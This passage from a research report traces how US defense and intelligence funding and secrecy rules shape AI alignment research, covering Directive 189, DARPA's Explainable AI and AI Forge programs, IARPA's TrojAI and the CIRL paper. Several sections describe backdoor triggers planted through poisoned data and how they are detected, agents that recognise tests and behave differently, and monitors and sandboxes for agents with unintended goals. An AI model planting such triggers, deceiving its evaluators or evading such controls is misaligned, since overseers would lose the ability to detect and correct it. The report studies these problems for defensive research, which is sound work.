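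Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed a policy that scientists had fought for. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* was more cautious and found a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. The text has several gaps. Agencies must review existing grants periodically, so they may classify a project after it has begun. The ban on other restrictions has an exception for "applicable U.S. Statutes", which include the Invention Secrecy Act, the law behind the order to Davida. The definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research and industrial development. Because this is a presidential directive rather than an act of Congress, a later president could withdraw it.

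No president has rescinded the directive. In September 2025 COGR, an association of research universities, reported that the Defense Department had reaffirmed its commitment to the policy. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) describes the directive as still current but under pressure. Following the same principle, export rules let researchers share unpublished technology with foreign colleagues if it comes from fundamental research and they intend to publish it. A researcher who accepts a publication restriction for security or commercial reasons can lose that exemption, and may then need a license to work with a foreign student.

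Recent measures mostly restrict whom researchers work with, a subject the directive hardly mentions. In January 2026, the Department of War announced a new security initiative for fundamental research in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. The American Institute of Physics reports that Congress extended for a year a provision that discourages the department from funding fundamental research with certain Chinese and Russian institutions. Congress dropped a proposal to bar lead researchers on defense projects from working with foreign entities of concern for three years.

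In August 2026 the Pentagon told 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026). Institutions cut foreign research ties to comply, as Peck reports in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026). Their scientists may still publish everything but have fewer people to collaborate with.

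### Why open research survived

The US government's weak legal power over academics who wanted to present their research explains much of what happened between 1977 and 1981. Nobody tested Meyer's threat in court, and the secrecy orders applied only to patent applicants. Governments had much firmer control over their own employees, which is why Ellis and Cocks stayed silent for more than 20 years.

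The law still frightened some students out of presenting their own work, so universities' willingness to share the risk mattered. Universities and researchers also had a funder other than the NSA. If the NSA had been the only legal funder, as one researcher had feared in 1975, Rivest and Adleman would have had to accept its terms or find private money.

Researchers abroad rediscovered differential cryptanalysis too late to decide that dispute, but their work limited how long secrecy could last. Biham and Shamir worked at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, where an American secrecy order would have had no force. Even so, about 16 years passed before foreign researchers published the technique, longer than many security officials could reasonably hope to keep an idea secret.

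Commercial demand probably did more to make the field grow than to keep it open. By 1996 it was strong enough to affect policy. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* describes a National Research Council panel that included computer entrepreneurs and called for looser export controls on encryption. But the bank that wanted secure cash machines did not need IBM to publish its methods. IBM kept them secret for about 20 years, while the universities insisted on publishing. Weak law and an independent funder seem to best explain why open research survived the first few years, though all four causes overlapped.

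### What carries over to AI

Demand for AI is enormous, but a company can meet it by selling access to a model without explaining how the model works. IBM's silence is a worrying precedent, because the NSA apparently only had to talk to one company to get it. A few companies own the largest AI models, so a government that wanted to keep an alignment result quiet would have few people to persuade. The companies do have bargaining power. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) acknowledges that the private sector has critical capabilities the government lacks. It is unclear whether the companies would use that power to defend publication.

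Universities today are in a weaker position than MIT was. Rivest could do mathematics without permission from the NSA or IBM. Researchers who want to examine the internal workings of a company's largest model need the company's cooperation, which usually comes with the approval rules that Strauss and colleagues describe. If a university rejects those rules, its researchers may have to study a smaller model or an openly released one.

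The law offers less protection too. Directive 189 covers federally funded fundamental research, so a professor with an unclassified defense grant for interpretability would benefit from it. A company's proprietary research falls outside the definition of fundamental research, even if it produces the same result. The 2026 strategy lists "interpretability and control" among the technologies critical to national security and calls for automated security checks on research proposals. It also calls for agencies to reduce over-classification, on the grounds that excessive secrecy keeps useful people out. Some AI safety work was already secret by 2026.

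A voluntary review like the cryptographers' would be hard to repeat. Wallerstein thought it suited a field with a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year and one agency that understood them all. Mechanistic interpretability alone now produces several times as many papers.

Outside researchers should still be able to rediscover general ideas, probably faster than they did with codes, since many more people are looking. These ideas, such as a theorem about idealized agents or a new way to train a model to be honest, are not specific to any one system. But outsiders may never be able to reproduce a finding about why a particular company's model deceives its testers if they don't have the model. Attack methods would be the hardest to keep open. If researchers found a way to make many different models abandon their safeguards, a defense agency would have the same reason to hide it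 that the NSA had for hiding differential cryptanalysis, and other developers could go on building models with that weakness.

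## Defense programs on explanation, robustness and human values before 2026

US defense and intelligence agencies were more open about the weaknesses of machine learning than they had been about cryptography. From 2017 they paid for public research on several problems that alignment researchers also study, though they seldom called it "alignment".

### Explainable AI

DARPA's Explainable AI program ran from 2017 to 2021. Its researchers worked on a form of interpretability, building systems that could explain their conclusions to users. DARPA argued in its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) that developers, users and senior leaders would not feel confident enough to deploy AI in sensitive missions unless it could explain itself in terms they understood.

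The table combines figures from that document and its 2019 edition, in millions of dollars per fiscal year. It includes Assured Autonomy, which DARPA described as an outgrowth of Explainable AI. Assured Autonomy researchers looked for ways to guarantee that a system with learned parts would stay safe, including monitors that detect when the system's surroundings no longer resemble its training data. Such a monitor might have detected that the coin had moved in CoinRun.

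| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | 11.1 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 26.1 |
| Assured Autonomy | – | 15.7 | 17.5 | 25.6 |
| Whole budget line for this kind of AI | 55.9 | 69.2 | 96.9 | 161.2 |
| The two programs' share of the line | 20% | 48% | 38% | 32% |

Explainable AI's budget totaled about $73 million over these four years, and the program continued into 2021. Its 2018 budget alone was about 17 times the total of all the interpretability grants that *A Genealogy of AI Safety* itemizes, although that list leaves out company salaries. After 2018, the two programs' funding grew, but their share of the budget line fell because DARPA was starting other AI programs.

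*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) reports that eleven teams began building explainable systems in May 2017 and that another team studied the psychology of explanation. *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project* (Daigle, 2017) reports that a team led by Charles River Analytics had a four-year contract worth close to $8 million. DARPA had ruled out grants when it called for proposals, so the teams worked under contracts and similar agreements, which usually give an agency more say over the work than grants do.

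Some teams changed how a neural network learned so that it would pick up features people could recognize. Others used kinds of models that are easier to follow. Still others kept the original model unchanged, ran experiments on it and built a simpler model that behaved roughly the same way.

### Testing explanations on people

DARPA wanted evidence that the explanations helped people. About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, according to 2021 slides by DARPA's Matt Turek (*Explainable AI (XAI)*). Roughly 10,800 worked through an experiment on their own, for example on a website that pays people for small tasks. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video.

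A team from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked on an algorithm that looks for collapsed lungs in medical images. Their system explained each diagnosis by showing the radiologist the other images most likely to teach how the algorithm had reached its decision. The radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had a collapsed lung. A doctor who can predict the algorithm's answer has a better chance of noticing when it is wrong.

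Overall, users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but they performed better with explanations only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. They also took effort to read, which could make users perform worse. Users' trust rose much more when they could give the system advice, such as written rules for a self-driving car, than when the system only explained its decisions.

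One team's account, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, is more pessimistic. The team worked with reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards as the CoinRun agent did, and found that many of those that seemed to perform best were extremely brittle and hard to explain. Explanations also had to be closely tailored to the situation, so a method that worked in one setting might not work in another.

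Testing explanations on so many people was unusual. MIT Lincoln Laboratory later surveyed explainable AI research and found that researchers often do not test their methods on people at all. DARPA therefore seems to have influenced the program's methods as well as its topic, probably for the better.

These tests don't measure whether an explanation is true, which alignment researchers need to know. DARPA's stated goal was "appropriate" trust, and the finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong is encouraging. But suppose people were given the explanation that the CoinRun agent runs toward the coin. They could correctly predict its behavior on every training level, and they would probably trust it more, even though the explanation was false. Mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the computation itself, grew mostly after the program ended and with other funders.

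### Hidden triggers and deceptive inputs

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence rather than the Pentagon, but its concerns overlap with the military's. In 2019 it announced TrojAI, a program to detect trojans in AI models. A trojan is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model, often by tampering with its training data. The model passes ordinary tests and misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears. Government agencies often get models from outside suppliers without seeing the training data, so IARPA wanted methods for inspecting finished models.

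*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the program's final report, describes two main methods. One of these, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's learned numbers without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when researchers had other models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a trojan were too faint to stand out.

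The other method, trigger inversion, works backward from the misbehavior. Suppose a tester suspects that some mark makes a model read stop signs as speed limit signs. An algorithm searches for the smallest patch that has this effect on every stop sign. In a clean model, the patch would have to cover much of the sign. If a few pixels are enough, the tester has probably found a trigger. Trigger inversion needs far more computing power, but it was arguably the more successful method in the program's contests, especially as the models grew.

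Those contests were a version of the common task method. NIST ran the teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. IARPA also released the datasets, but fewer outside researchers took part than Reese and colleagues had hoped.

A method that worked on images often failed on text and needed a lot of work to adapt. In 2022 IARPA extended the program to include removing trojans, but researchers still cannot be sure that a model is clean after removing one. Large language models were even harder, because an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger, and there are far too many possible texts to search. Reese and colleagues call these models "a security crisis" and consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for them.

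The program's most useful result for alignment research, which IARPA had not set out to find, was that models can develop "natural" trojans without any attacker, by learning a shortcut from their training data. For example, a model that has only seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize a cow, and someone could exploit that as easily as a planted trigger. The CoinRun agent had learned the same kind of shortcut. Reese and colleagues report that some of the detection methods can also help find and fix such flaws.

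In a joint project between the Explainable AI and TrojAI programs, Carnegie Mellon researchers showed that exploiting a poisoned model does not require the exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker can do it. They also found that a person using one of the explanation tools detected poisoned models better than the automated systems available around September 2020.

DARPA's GARD program, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, dealt with attackers who change a model's inputs but not the model itself. The program, announced in 2019, aimed to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable and defenses that would work against many kinds of attack. Its public tools included Armory, which lets researchers run the same attacks against different defenses. The program also released APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches designed to fool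 object-recognition systems.

Both programs assumed an attacker, which made the research easier to score. Researchers can plant a trojan themselves, so they know which models are bad and can count how many a detector finds. They usually don't know which models have picked up a bad goal by accident. A funder that wants measurable progress therefore has a reason to prefer research on planted flaws, even if it worries about both kinds.

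### Measuring agreement with trusted people

DARPA planned some work on human values as well as on explanation and robustness. Its 2019 budget included "human-aligned agent technologies" that would learn to help individual operators with planning. These agents were to be aligned with the person using them.

In 2021 Turek was working on the harder problem of how to evaluate a decision that has no right answer. In triage, for example, a medic with too little time or equipment decides whom to treat first. Every option may be bad, and experienced people disagree.

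Turek borrowed an idea from medical imaging. Radiologists outlining the same brain tumor draw slightly different borders, so it makes sense to compare a computer's outline with the range of theirs. To do the same for decisions, researchers give difficult scenarios to trusted people and to the system they are testing. They turn each set of responses into a description of how that decision-maker tends to choose, then compare the system's description with the spread of the people's descriptions to produce an alignment score.

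As a simplified example, suppose each scenario asks whether to treat a patient who will probably die or a less badly wounded one who will probably live. The trusted medics choose the second patient in 80 percent of cases. System A does so in 70 percent and System B in 10 percent. If the score is 1 minus the difference between a system's rate and the medics' rate, A gets 0.9 and B gets 0.3. A real measure would also have to reflect how much the medics disagree, which the average doesn't show.

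In 2022, DARPA began In the Moment, a program based on this approach and managed by Turek. Its researchers compare algorithms' decisions with those of trusted people in battlefield triage, first for small units and then for mass-casualty events.

This is a fairly careful kind of value alignment. It allows for disagreement among people, and it lets researchers check whether a system's priorities match a medic's before anyone relies on it. But a high score doesn't show that the medics are right, and the score depends entirely on who the trusted people are. System B might agree very well with a different group of doctors, or with the wounded civilians and captured enemy soldiers among the patients.

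DARPA's ASIMOV program (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), which began in 2024, covers autonomous systems more generally. Its researchers are developing benchmarks to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. They are not building the systems themselves. DARPA used the Pentagon's responsible AI policy as the starting point for the standards.

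Defense agencies have paid for research on human values, but in these two programs the agency or its parent department chose whose values to measure. The work could still help other researchers, because a method for comparing a system with military medics should also work with a panel of patients. It helps much less with choosing the panel.

### DARPA and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

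Defense money also reached value learning, though less deliberately. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is one of the best-known early papers on the subject. It describes a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. The robot has to infer it from the person's actions.

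In the paper's example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the person and one of each item is worth 1.00, so someone acting only for immediate reward would make two staples. The robot would then infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

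Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that people can sometimes show a robot what they want better by acting as a teacher than by doing the task as well as they can. They tested this on a simulated robot that learned to move around a grid from demonstrations. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, demonstrations designed to teach led to significantly better results than demonstrations designed to earn the most reward.

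The paper's acknowledgments list DARPA's SIMPLEX program and a contract from DARPA's Defense Sciences Office. That office ran SIMPLEX, so the two entries may refer to the same award. The others listed are the Future of Life Institute, the Center for Human Compatible AI and the Berkeley Deep Drive Center. Hadfield-Menell also had a National Science Foundation fellowship.

SIMPLEX stands for Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery, a goal with no obvious connection to teaching robots to respect their owners' wishes. The acknowledgments do not show how much each funder paid or whether anyone at DARPA asked for this research. The paper had so many other funders that it might well have appeared without DARPA's support. It does show that defense money could reach value learning ten years before AI Forge and support research with no visible military purpose, though one paper cannot establish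 how common such support was in the field's early years.

### What the Pentagon's calls for proposals ask for

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, doubt that this kind of freedom means much. They examined solicitations, in which funders publicly describe the research they want. They started with 46,175 from the federal government's public grants database and kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department. After discarding files in other formats, they had 7,187 PDFs, issued between late 2007 and late 2023.

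Widder and colleagues had too many documents to read, so they used software to decide where to look. One tool searched the text, and another grouped calls with nearly identical titles, which showed the programs that the department reissued regularly. A topic model, which sorts text by the words that tend to occur together, divided the documents into 40 themes. The researchers then read selected calls closely, including three long-running series of basic research programs and a set of DARPA calls on AI for the battlefield.

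Widder and colleagues argue that calls for "basic research" still steer work toward military ends. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, for example, invites "blue sky" research without specific applications in mind, but requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs. Its aims include training students for the defense workforce. An Army call for research on laser-based sensing at historically Black colleges and universities mentions artillery targeting as a possible use. Researchers who want the money learn to describe their problems in these terms. Widder and colleagues think the label "basic" then lets these researchers avoid asking how the military might use their results.

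Changes in some of the fellowship's topics over the years are stronger evidence of redirected research than a mention of artillery in a call, which does not by itself change what a scientist does in the laboratory. In 2016 the neuroscience topic included helping soldiers cope with lack of sleep and recover from brain injuries. Later calls focused mainly on what AI researchers could learn from the brain, and proposed using brain-machine interfaces to connect soldiers to AI systems rather than to help them recover.

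The department also changed its view of deep learning, the use of large neural networks. In 2017 and 2018, while deep learning was taking over the rest of the field, the department criticized the technique's "crippling fragility" in its calls for proposals. Worries about reliability led it to exclude proposals that used deep learning from several calls. From about 2020, it treated the spread of AI as inevitable in its calls, but still acknowledged that neural networks came with few guarantees about their behavior.

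Widder and colleagues argue that researchers also shaped what the military asked for, since new techniques tended to appear in the calls soon after they became popular among academics. They call this two-way influence "mutual enlistment". Their argument resembles Kevles's defense of the physicists, but they think mutual enlistment makes researchers more responsible for the results.

They openly criticize American militarism, and one of them, Gururaja, acknowledges that military funding partly supports his other work. They call their findings indicative because they chose which documents to read and did not count how often calls for basic research mention a military use, so readers cannot tell whether the fellowship call is typical. The grants database would also tend to miss research that the Pentagon buys purely through contracts.

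A more serious limit is that Widder and colleagues studied calls for proposals, not the research that resulted. A call shows what a funder hopes for, or what an official thinks will satisfy a superior. The AI researchers of the 1970s who tried to write military justifications for their projects went on doing much the same work. The solicitation for a program on scientific discovery gave little hint that it would lead to a theorem about paperclips and staples. Widder and colleagues suggest that studying the contracts awarded would deepen their work. Such a study would need to trace a series of calls to the published papers and check whether the research changed when the calls did.

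## AI Forge: DARPA's 2026 agenda for alignment research

AI Forge is DARPA's program for university research on making AI systems understandable, controllable and secure against attack. DARPA has not yet published any results from it, so the evidence so far is what the Pentagon asked researchers to do, the same kind of evidence that Widder and colleagues had.

### From the Action Plan to the roadmap

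The White House proposed the program in one sentence of its July 2025 AI Action Plan. DARPA would lead research on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, working with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 to agree on specific problems within those three themes. Eight leading AI companies took part, along with chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. DARPA's accounts of the workshop mention no university researchers, although universities were going to do the research. In the early 1970s, by contrast, ARPA's grantees met for a few days at a time to help it plan its next projects.

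*AI Forge*, DARPA's roadmap from the workshop, appeared in June 2026. It sets out 15 research challenges, five under each theme, and DARPA plans to revise it every six months. In a request for information dated June 1, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA asked universities what they could contribute. It received nearly 130 responses.

DARPA justifies the program by arguing that companies neglect problems that matter to national security but have no immediate commercial payoff. The program's manager, Marge (2026), wrote in the conference slides *Frontier AI for National Security*, "The market will not solve this organically." This argument is more convincing for control than for interpretability, because Delaney and colleagues found many company papers on interpretability but none on control.

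DARPA also hopes to influence research that it doesn't pay for. It wants to make these problems less risky for companies to invest in, and it writes that its focus on security and reliability "helps steer the broader AI community" toward capabilities that national security needs.

### Explanations that operators can use

Under the interpretability theme, DARPA wants explanations that help a particular person do a particular job, which it calls "operational interpretability". Many current methods show only that a feature was correlated with a decision. DARPA wants to know which internal mechanisms caused the decision, so that operators can predict what a model will do under stress. In CoinRun, a simple tool might show that part of the network responds whenever the coin is in view. A causal test would switch that part off, and if the agent still ran to the right-hand wall, the coin was not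 its goal.

Some failures appear only after a long series of steps, and investigators may be unable to inspect the model's internals. For example, a supply-planning agent might order the wrong fuel at step 400 because it misread a message at step 12. An investigator could replay the run many times, changing one early step each time, until the mistake disappeared. DARPA wants tools that can trace such failures to their source and keep records reliable enough to assign responsibility.

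Experts cannot study every model by hand, so DARPA also wants software to produce the explanations. DARPA recognizes that the software might write "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much, and asks for continuous checks on whether the explanations are true. The user studies in the Explainable AI program did not check this.

A fourth challenge is to extend interpretability to agents. An explanation has to cover a whole sequence of actions, including how the system set goals, made plans, used tools and updated its memory.

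The remaining challenge under this theme is evaluation. DARPA asks how people can check scientific results from AI systems with more expertise than their own. It suggests scalable oversight and automated judges, and wants researchers to test whether the judges are reliable. Researchers working on debate could plausibly apply under this heading.

### What DARPA means by control

DARPA's definition of AI control covers any technique for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) describes control more narrowly, as a set of plans for keeping AI systems safe even if they try to avoid control. A control researcher in this narrower sense might write a second program that stops the CoinRun agent when it runs past the coin. DARPA's definition would also cover training the agent to go for the coin, which most researchers would call alignment.

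The first control challenge, on "verifiable steerability", is about that kind of training. DARPA says it can go wrong because developers may reward the wrong thing, or because a model may learn something that works in training but fails in a new situation, as the CoinRun agent did. DARPA wants models that recognize when they are uncertain and stop to ask for guidance if the stakes are high, a goal that would be familiar to researchers who study corrigibility.

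DARPA's definition refers to human intent, but DARPA describes failure in three of the five control challenges as a departure from "operator intent". By that standard, a system that carried out an operator's unlawful order would be under control, unless someone had set its limits to block such orders.

The challenge on sandboxes comes closest to the narrower meaning of control. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. DARPA tells researchers to assume the agent inside may have learned goals its operator never intended, and wants sandboxes that are "provably secure-by-construction". One use is to stop an agent that works across several classification levels from leaking secrets. Bell and LaPadula worked on the same problem for the Air Force in the 1970s, when proofs about real programs took much longer to write than their sponsors had hoped.

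DARPA asks for guaranteed containment "without degrading mission effectiveness". Almost any safeguard reduces effectiveness somewhat, though. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, approving them all in advance would take more than eight hours. DARPA suggests sorting actions by risk instead. If only the 20 riskiest need approval in advance, the delay falls to 10 minutes, and auditors can check a sample of the others later. But an agent with bad goals could still do damage through actions rated as safe.

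DARPA acknowledges such trade-offs when it explains the challenge, so it isn't demanding safeguards without drawbacks. But its wording implies that the pace of the mission is fixed and the safeguard must fit around it. A researcher whose method works well but slows everything down may find it harder to persuade DARPA than to persuade a philanthropist.

The same condition appears in the challenge on controlling an agent while it runs. DARPA wants monitors that respond to signs of trouble by overriding the agent's instructions, adjusting the network's internal activity or taking away a tool, all "without degrading mission performance". If the agent has to pause, this should not disrupt a fast-moving operation.

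Another control challenge is provenance, a record of where every part of an AI system came from. This record is hard to keep when AI agents write some of the code and training data. Developers could sign each component cryptographically and run the old and new versions on the same tasks to see whether the behavior has changed. DARPA says this would let the military use AI "at scale with both speed and confidence", so it expects the research to make AI safer and also increase the military's use of it.

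The last control challenge is to develop tests that predict how an agent will perform in the field. Agents can sometimes recognize a test and behave differently, so DARPA wants evaluators to disrupt the agent's surroundings without warning and probe for deception and drifting goals. It also wants estimates of the risk of rare catastrophes, which average scores don't show.

### Robustness and continual learning

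DARPA's robustness challenges assume an intelligent attacker, who might plant a hidden trigger by tampering with a tiny number of training files. IARPA's TrojAI teams looked for such triggers in finished models. DARPA now thinks that probably no one can guarantee that data collected from the whole internet is clean, and wants training methods that limit how much any suspicious part of the data can affect a model.

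Two challenges deal with live attacks. In one, AI attackers probe a system thousands of times a second and adapt to its defenses. In the other, an enemy has taken over some agents in a group, and the rest must isolate them and still complete the mission. DARPA has long relied on scores, and it also wants robustness benchmarks credible enough for the officials who certify systems.

The most debatable challenge is on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use. DARPA "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", arguing that periodic retraining is often too slow when threats and conditions change quickly. It does not compare the benefits with the risks in detail.

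Alignment researchers might want to study whether that position is right. A system that keeps learning may behave differently a week after evaluators test it, so their results may no longer apply. DARPA asks for ways to recognize data that an enemy has planted and to remove its effects without retraining the whole system. It gives much less attention to systems that learn the wrong goal from honest data, as the CoinRun agent did. A researcher who thinks some military systems should not learn in use would have trouble proposing that under this challenge.

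### Who can apply, and on what terms

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the competition. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that operates the program's website, explains the steps. Universities join a forum and send Riverside a five-page abstract. A governing council chooses some teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day, then picks the winners. The winners have 12 months to do the research and demonstrate their results to the council.

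Marge shows DARPA leading the council and NSF co-leading it. AI companies sit on a scientific advisory board and supply computing power and credits for their models. In return, they can expect intellectual property, early software, access to talented researchers and DARPA's help with clearances for secure facilities. A separate national security board contributes military problems and possible uses.

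In June, DARPA said that projects would cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more and that it expected to fund several a year. The first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million, not counting computing. Ten projects at the cap would cost $15 million, about 4 percent of what Coefficient committed to AI safety and related work in 2025, so the direct effect on the field's budget would be small.

Access to companies' models may matter more to universities than the money. But credits usually let researchers query a model, not examine its internals, so teams studying causal mechanisms might still have to use openly released models unless the companies offer more than the website describes.

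Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, on one challenge, and its administration must endorse it. A university with dozens of alignment researchers therefore gets as many chances as one with none. The 129 institutions that GovSignals lists range from MIT and Berkeley to Central Connecticut State University. Philanthropists rely on their own contacts, so the rule could bring in people they would miss. But a second good idea from MIT may never reach DARPA, although its inventor could join another university's team.

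Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part, even as technical leads, but they need government approval before the pitch stage. Permanent residents also have to submit a justification form and identity documents. Because alignment research is so international, these rules could limit who chooses the research questions, even if other researchers can still work on them.

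The rules on publication are more generous. Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source license, and all the work must qualify as fundamental research, which Directive 189 protects. In a June request, DARPA told universities not to respond if they were unwilling to share intellectual property, and asked whether they could handle controlled or classified research. DARPA may be considering more restricted follow-up work, though the question alone doesn't establish that.

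An early copy of GovSignals' page showed no active projects, and DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards by the start of December 2026.

### The second cycle

For the second cycle, DARPA cut the 15 challenges to nine and added a fourth theme, assurance, meaning evidence that justifies relying on a system for a particular use. The table paraphrases the titles of the nine challenges, as given in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*.

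| Theme | Second-cycle challenges | Closest first-cycle challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Predict failures as they emerge; establish what caused them | Causal mechanisms; failures after many steps |
| Control | Enforce authorized limits; check steerability as conditions change; control autonomous research | Sandboxes; steerability |
| Robustness | Protect the mission against adaptive enemies; keep AI secure and available after a compromise | Adaptive attackers; poisoned data; multi-agent defense |
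| Assurance | Verify science beyond human expertise; keep evidence of reliability up to date | Scientific discovery; predictive evaluation |

The biggest addition is the challenge on autonomous research. The first roadmap used an AI scientist behaving dangerously only as an example of why sandboxes matter. The new challenge brings AI Forge closer to a central worry in alignment research, that AI systems will do more research with less supervision. Continual learning, provenance and multi-agent defense no longer have their own challenges, although broader ones may still cover them.

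DARPA now introduces the control theme by asking how to maintain "effective authority over agents" as mission objectives change. "Authority" describes the program's interest more precisely than the earlier phrase "human intent" because it refers to the people entitled to give orders.

The website also gives CAISI a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the new name does not necessarily mean that the center's subject has changed.

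### Comparing the challenges with experts' priorities

DARPA drew up its list with companies and government agencies. O'Brien and colleagues had surveyed a different group, inviting 515 researchers between December 2024 and March 2025 to rate the importance of areas of AI reliability and security. Of the 53 who responded, about half were academics, and most of the others worked for companies or nonprofits.

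The researchers rated areas they knew well, from a list of 105, on a scale of 1 to 5. Importance meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant that about $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two average ratings:

promise = importance × tractability

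An area with 4.5 for importance and 4 for tractability therefore scores 18 out of a possible 25. The table matches the 15 highest-ranked areas with the closest challenges from AI Forge's first cycle. A close match means DARPA asks for much the same research, and a partial match means it asks for some of it.

| Rank | Experts' priority | Closest AI Forge challenge | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | – | None |
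| 2 | Testing knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards | – | None |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | Predictive evaluation | Partial |
| 4 | Monitoring agents | Agent interpretability; control of running agents | Close |
| 5 | Testing hacking ability | – | None |
| 6 | Finding hidden abilities | Predictive evaluation | Partial |
| 7 | Measuring how agents treat one another | Multi-agent defense | Partial |
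| 8 | Multi-agent security | Multi-agent defense | Close |
| 9 | Estimating cyber threats from advanced AI | Adaptive attackers | Partial |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between values | – | None |
| 11 | Safety when many agents interact | Multi-agent defense | Partial |
| 12 | Understanding how language models reason | Causal mechanisms | Close |
| 13 | Checking and applying interpretability methods | Causal mechanisms; automated interpretability | Close |
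| 14 | Better evaluation methods | Predictive evaluation; robustness benchmarks | Close |
| 15 | Controlling untrusted models | Sandboxes | Close |

Six of the experts' priorities have a close match in DARPA's agenda, five have a partial one and four have none. Someone else might classify a few of the partial matches differently, but DARPA is asking for a good deal of research that specialists outside the military also wanted.

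Three of the four unmatched priorities concern dangerous abilities. Evaluations of these abilities test what a model could help a malicious user do, such as make a biological weapon. DARPA's challenges mostly concern whether a system will do what its operator wants. DARPA may have left the work on dangerous abilities to its partner CAISI, whose job is to test AI models.

DARPA also emphasizes some areas that the experts ranked lower. Defending against poisoned training data came 36th, supply chain integrity 41st and defending against malicious prompts 51st. The experts rated supply chain integrity as very important, at 4.57, but gave it only 3.00 for tractability, even with $10 million over two years. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that governments launch larger and longer programs for such security problems, but a first-cycle DARPA project gets at most $1.5 million for one year.

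The fourth unmatched priority is managing conflicts between values. The survey's five areas about choosing values for AI systems and building them in ranked 10th, 19th, 21st, 30th and 37th of the 76 areas that received enough ratings.

Only four people rated each of the value areas, so the areas' exact ranks mean little. If one of the four had rated the importance of value conflicts two points lower, its average importance would have fallen from 4.5 to 4 and its score from 18 to 16, moving it from 10th to joint 18th. O'Brien and colleagues also left all 11 areas on fairness and ethics out of the ranking because too few people rated them. They suggest that the many machine learning academics in the sample may have favored topics popular in their field.

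Still, survey respondents could rate those subjects if they wanted to. DARPA does not mention ethics, fairness, civilians or moral disagreement in its first roadmap. It refers only briefly to people other than the operator, saying that national security systems must protect individual privacy and that sandboxes should prevent harm from AI scientists that go wrong. The only disagreement it discusses is among human and AI judges of scientific work. In the conclusion, it hopes for AI whose performance is "aligned with our national security interests".

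DARPA does fund work on values in other programs, including work on medics' priorities and military ethics. A value learning project might fit AI Forge's steerability challenge if the system learned to infer what its operator wanted. But a project on what a system should do when the operator and the people affected want different things has no obvious place in AI Forge.

### AICRAFT

DARPA had already tried a much smaller experiment with alignment researchers, a pilot called AICRAFT (Artificial Intelligence Control Research Amplification & Framework for Talent). DARPA funds the pilot, and AE Studio, a technology company, runs it. AE Studio suspected that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them, while the United States has many more machine learning engineers than alignment specialists. The company wanted to find out whether those engineers could do most of the work.

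Applicants had until March 27, 2026 to describe a testable idea in 500 words. AE Studio planned to choose six applicants and give each a team of engineers for two weeks. Each researcher would receive $1,000 and spend about two hours a week directing at least 60 hours of work. The most promising project might then get another three months. AE Studio was particularly interested in risky ideas that no employer or donor would support.

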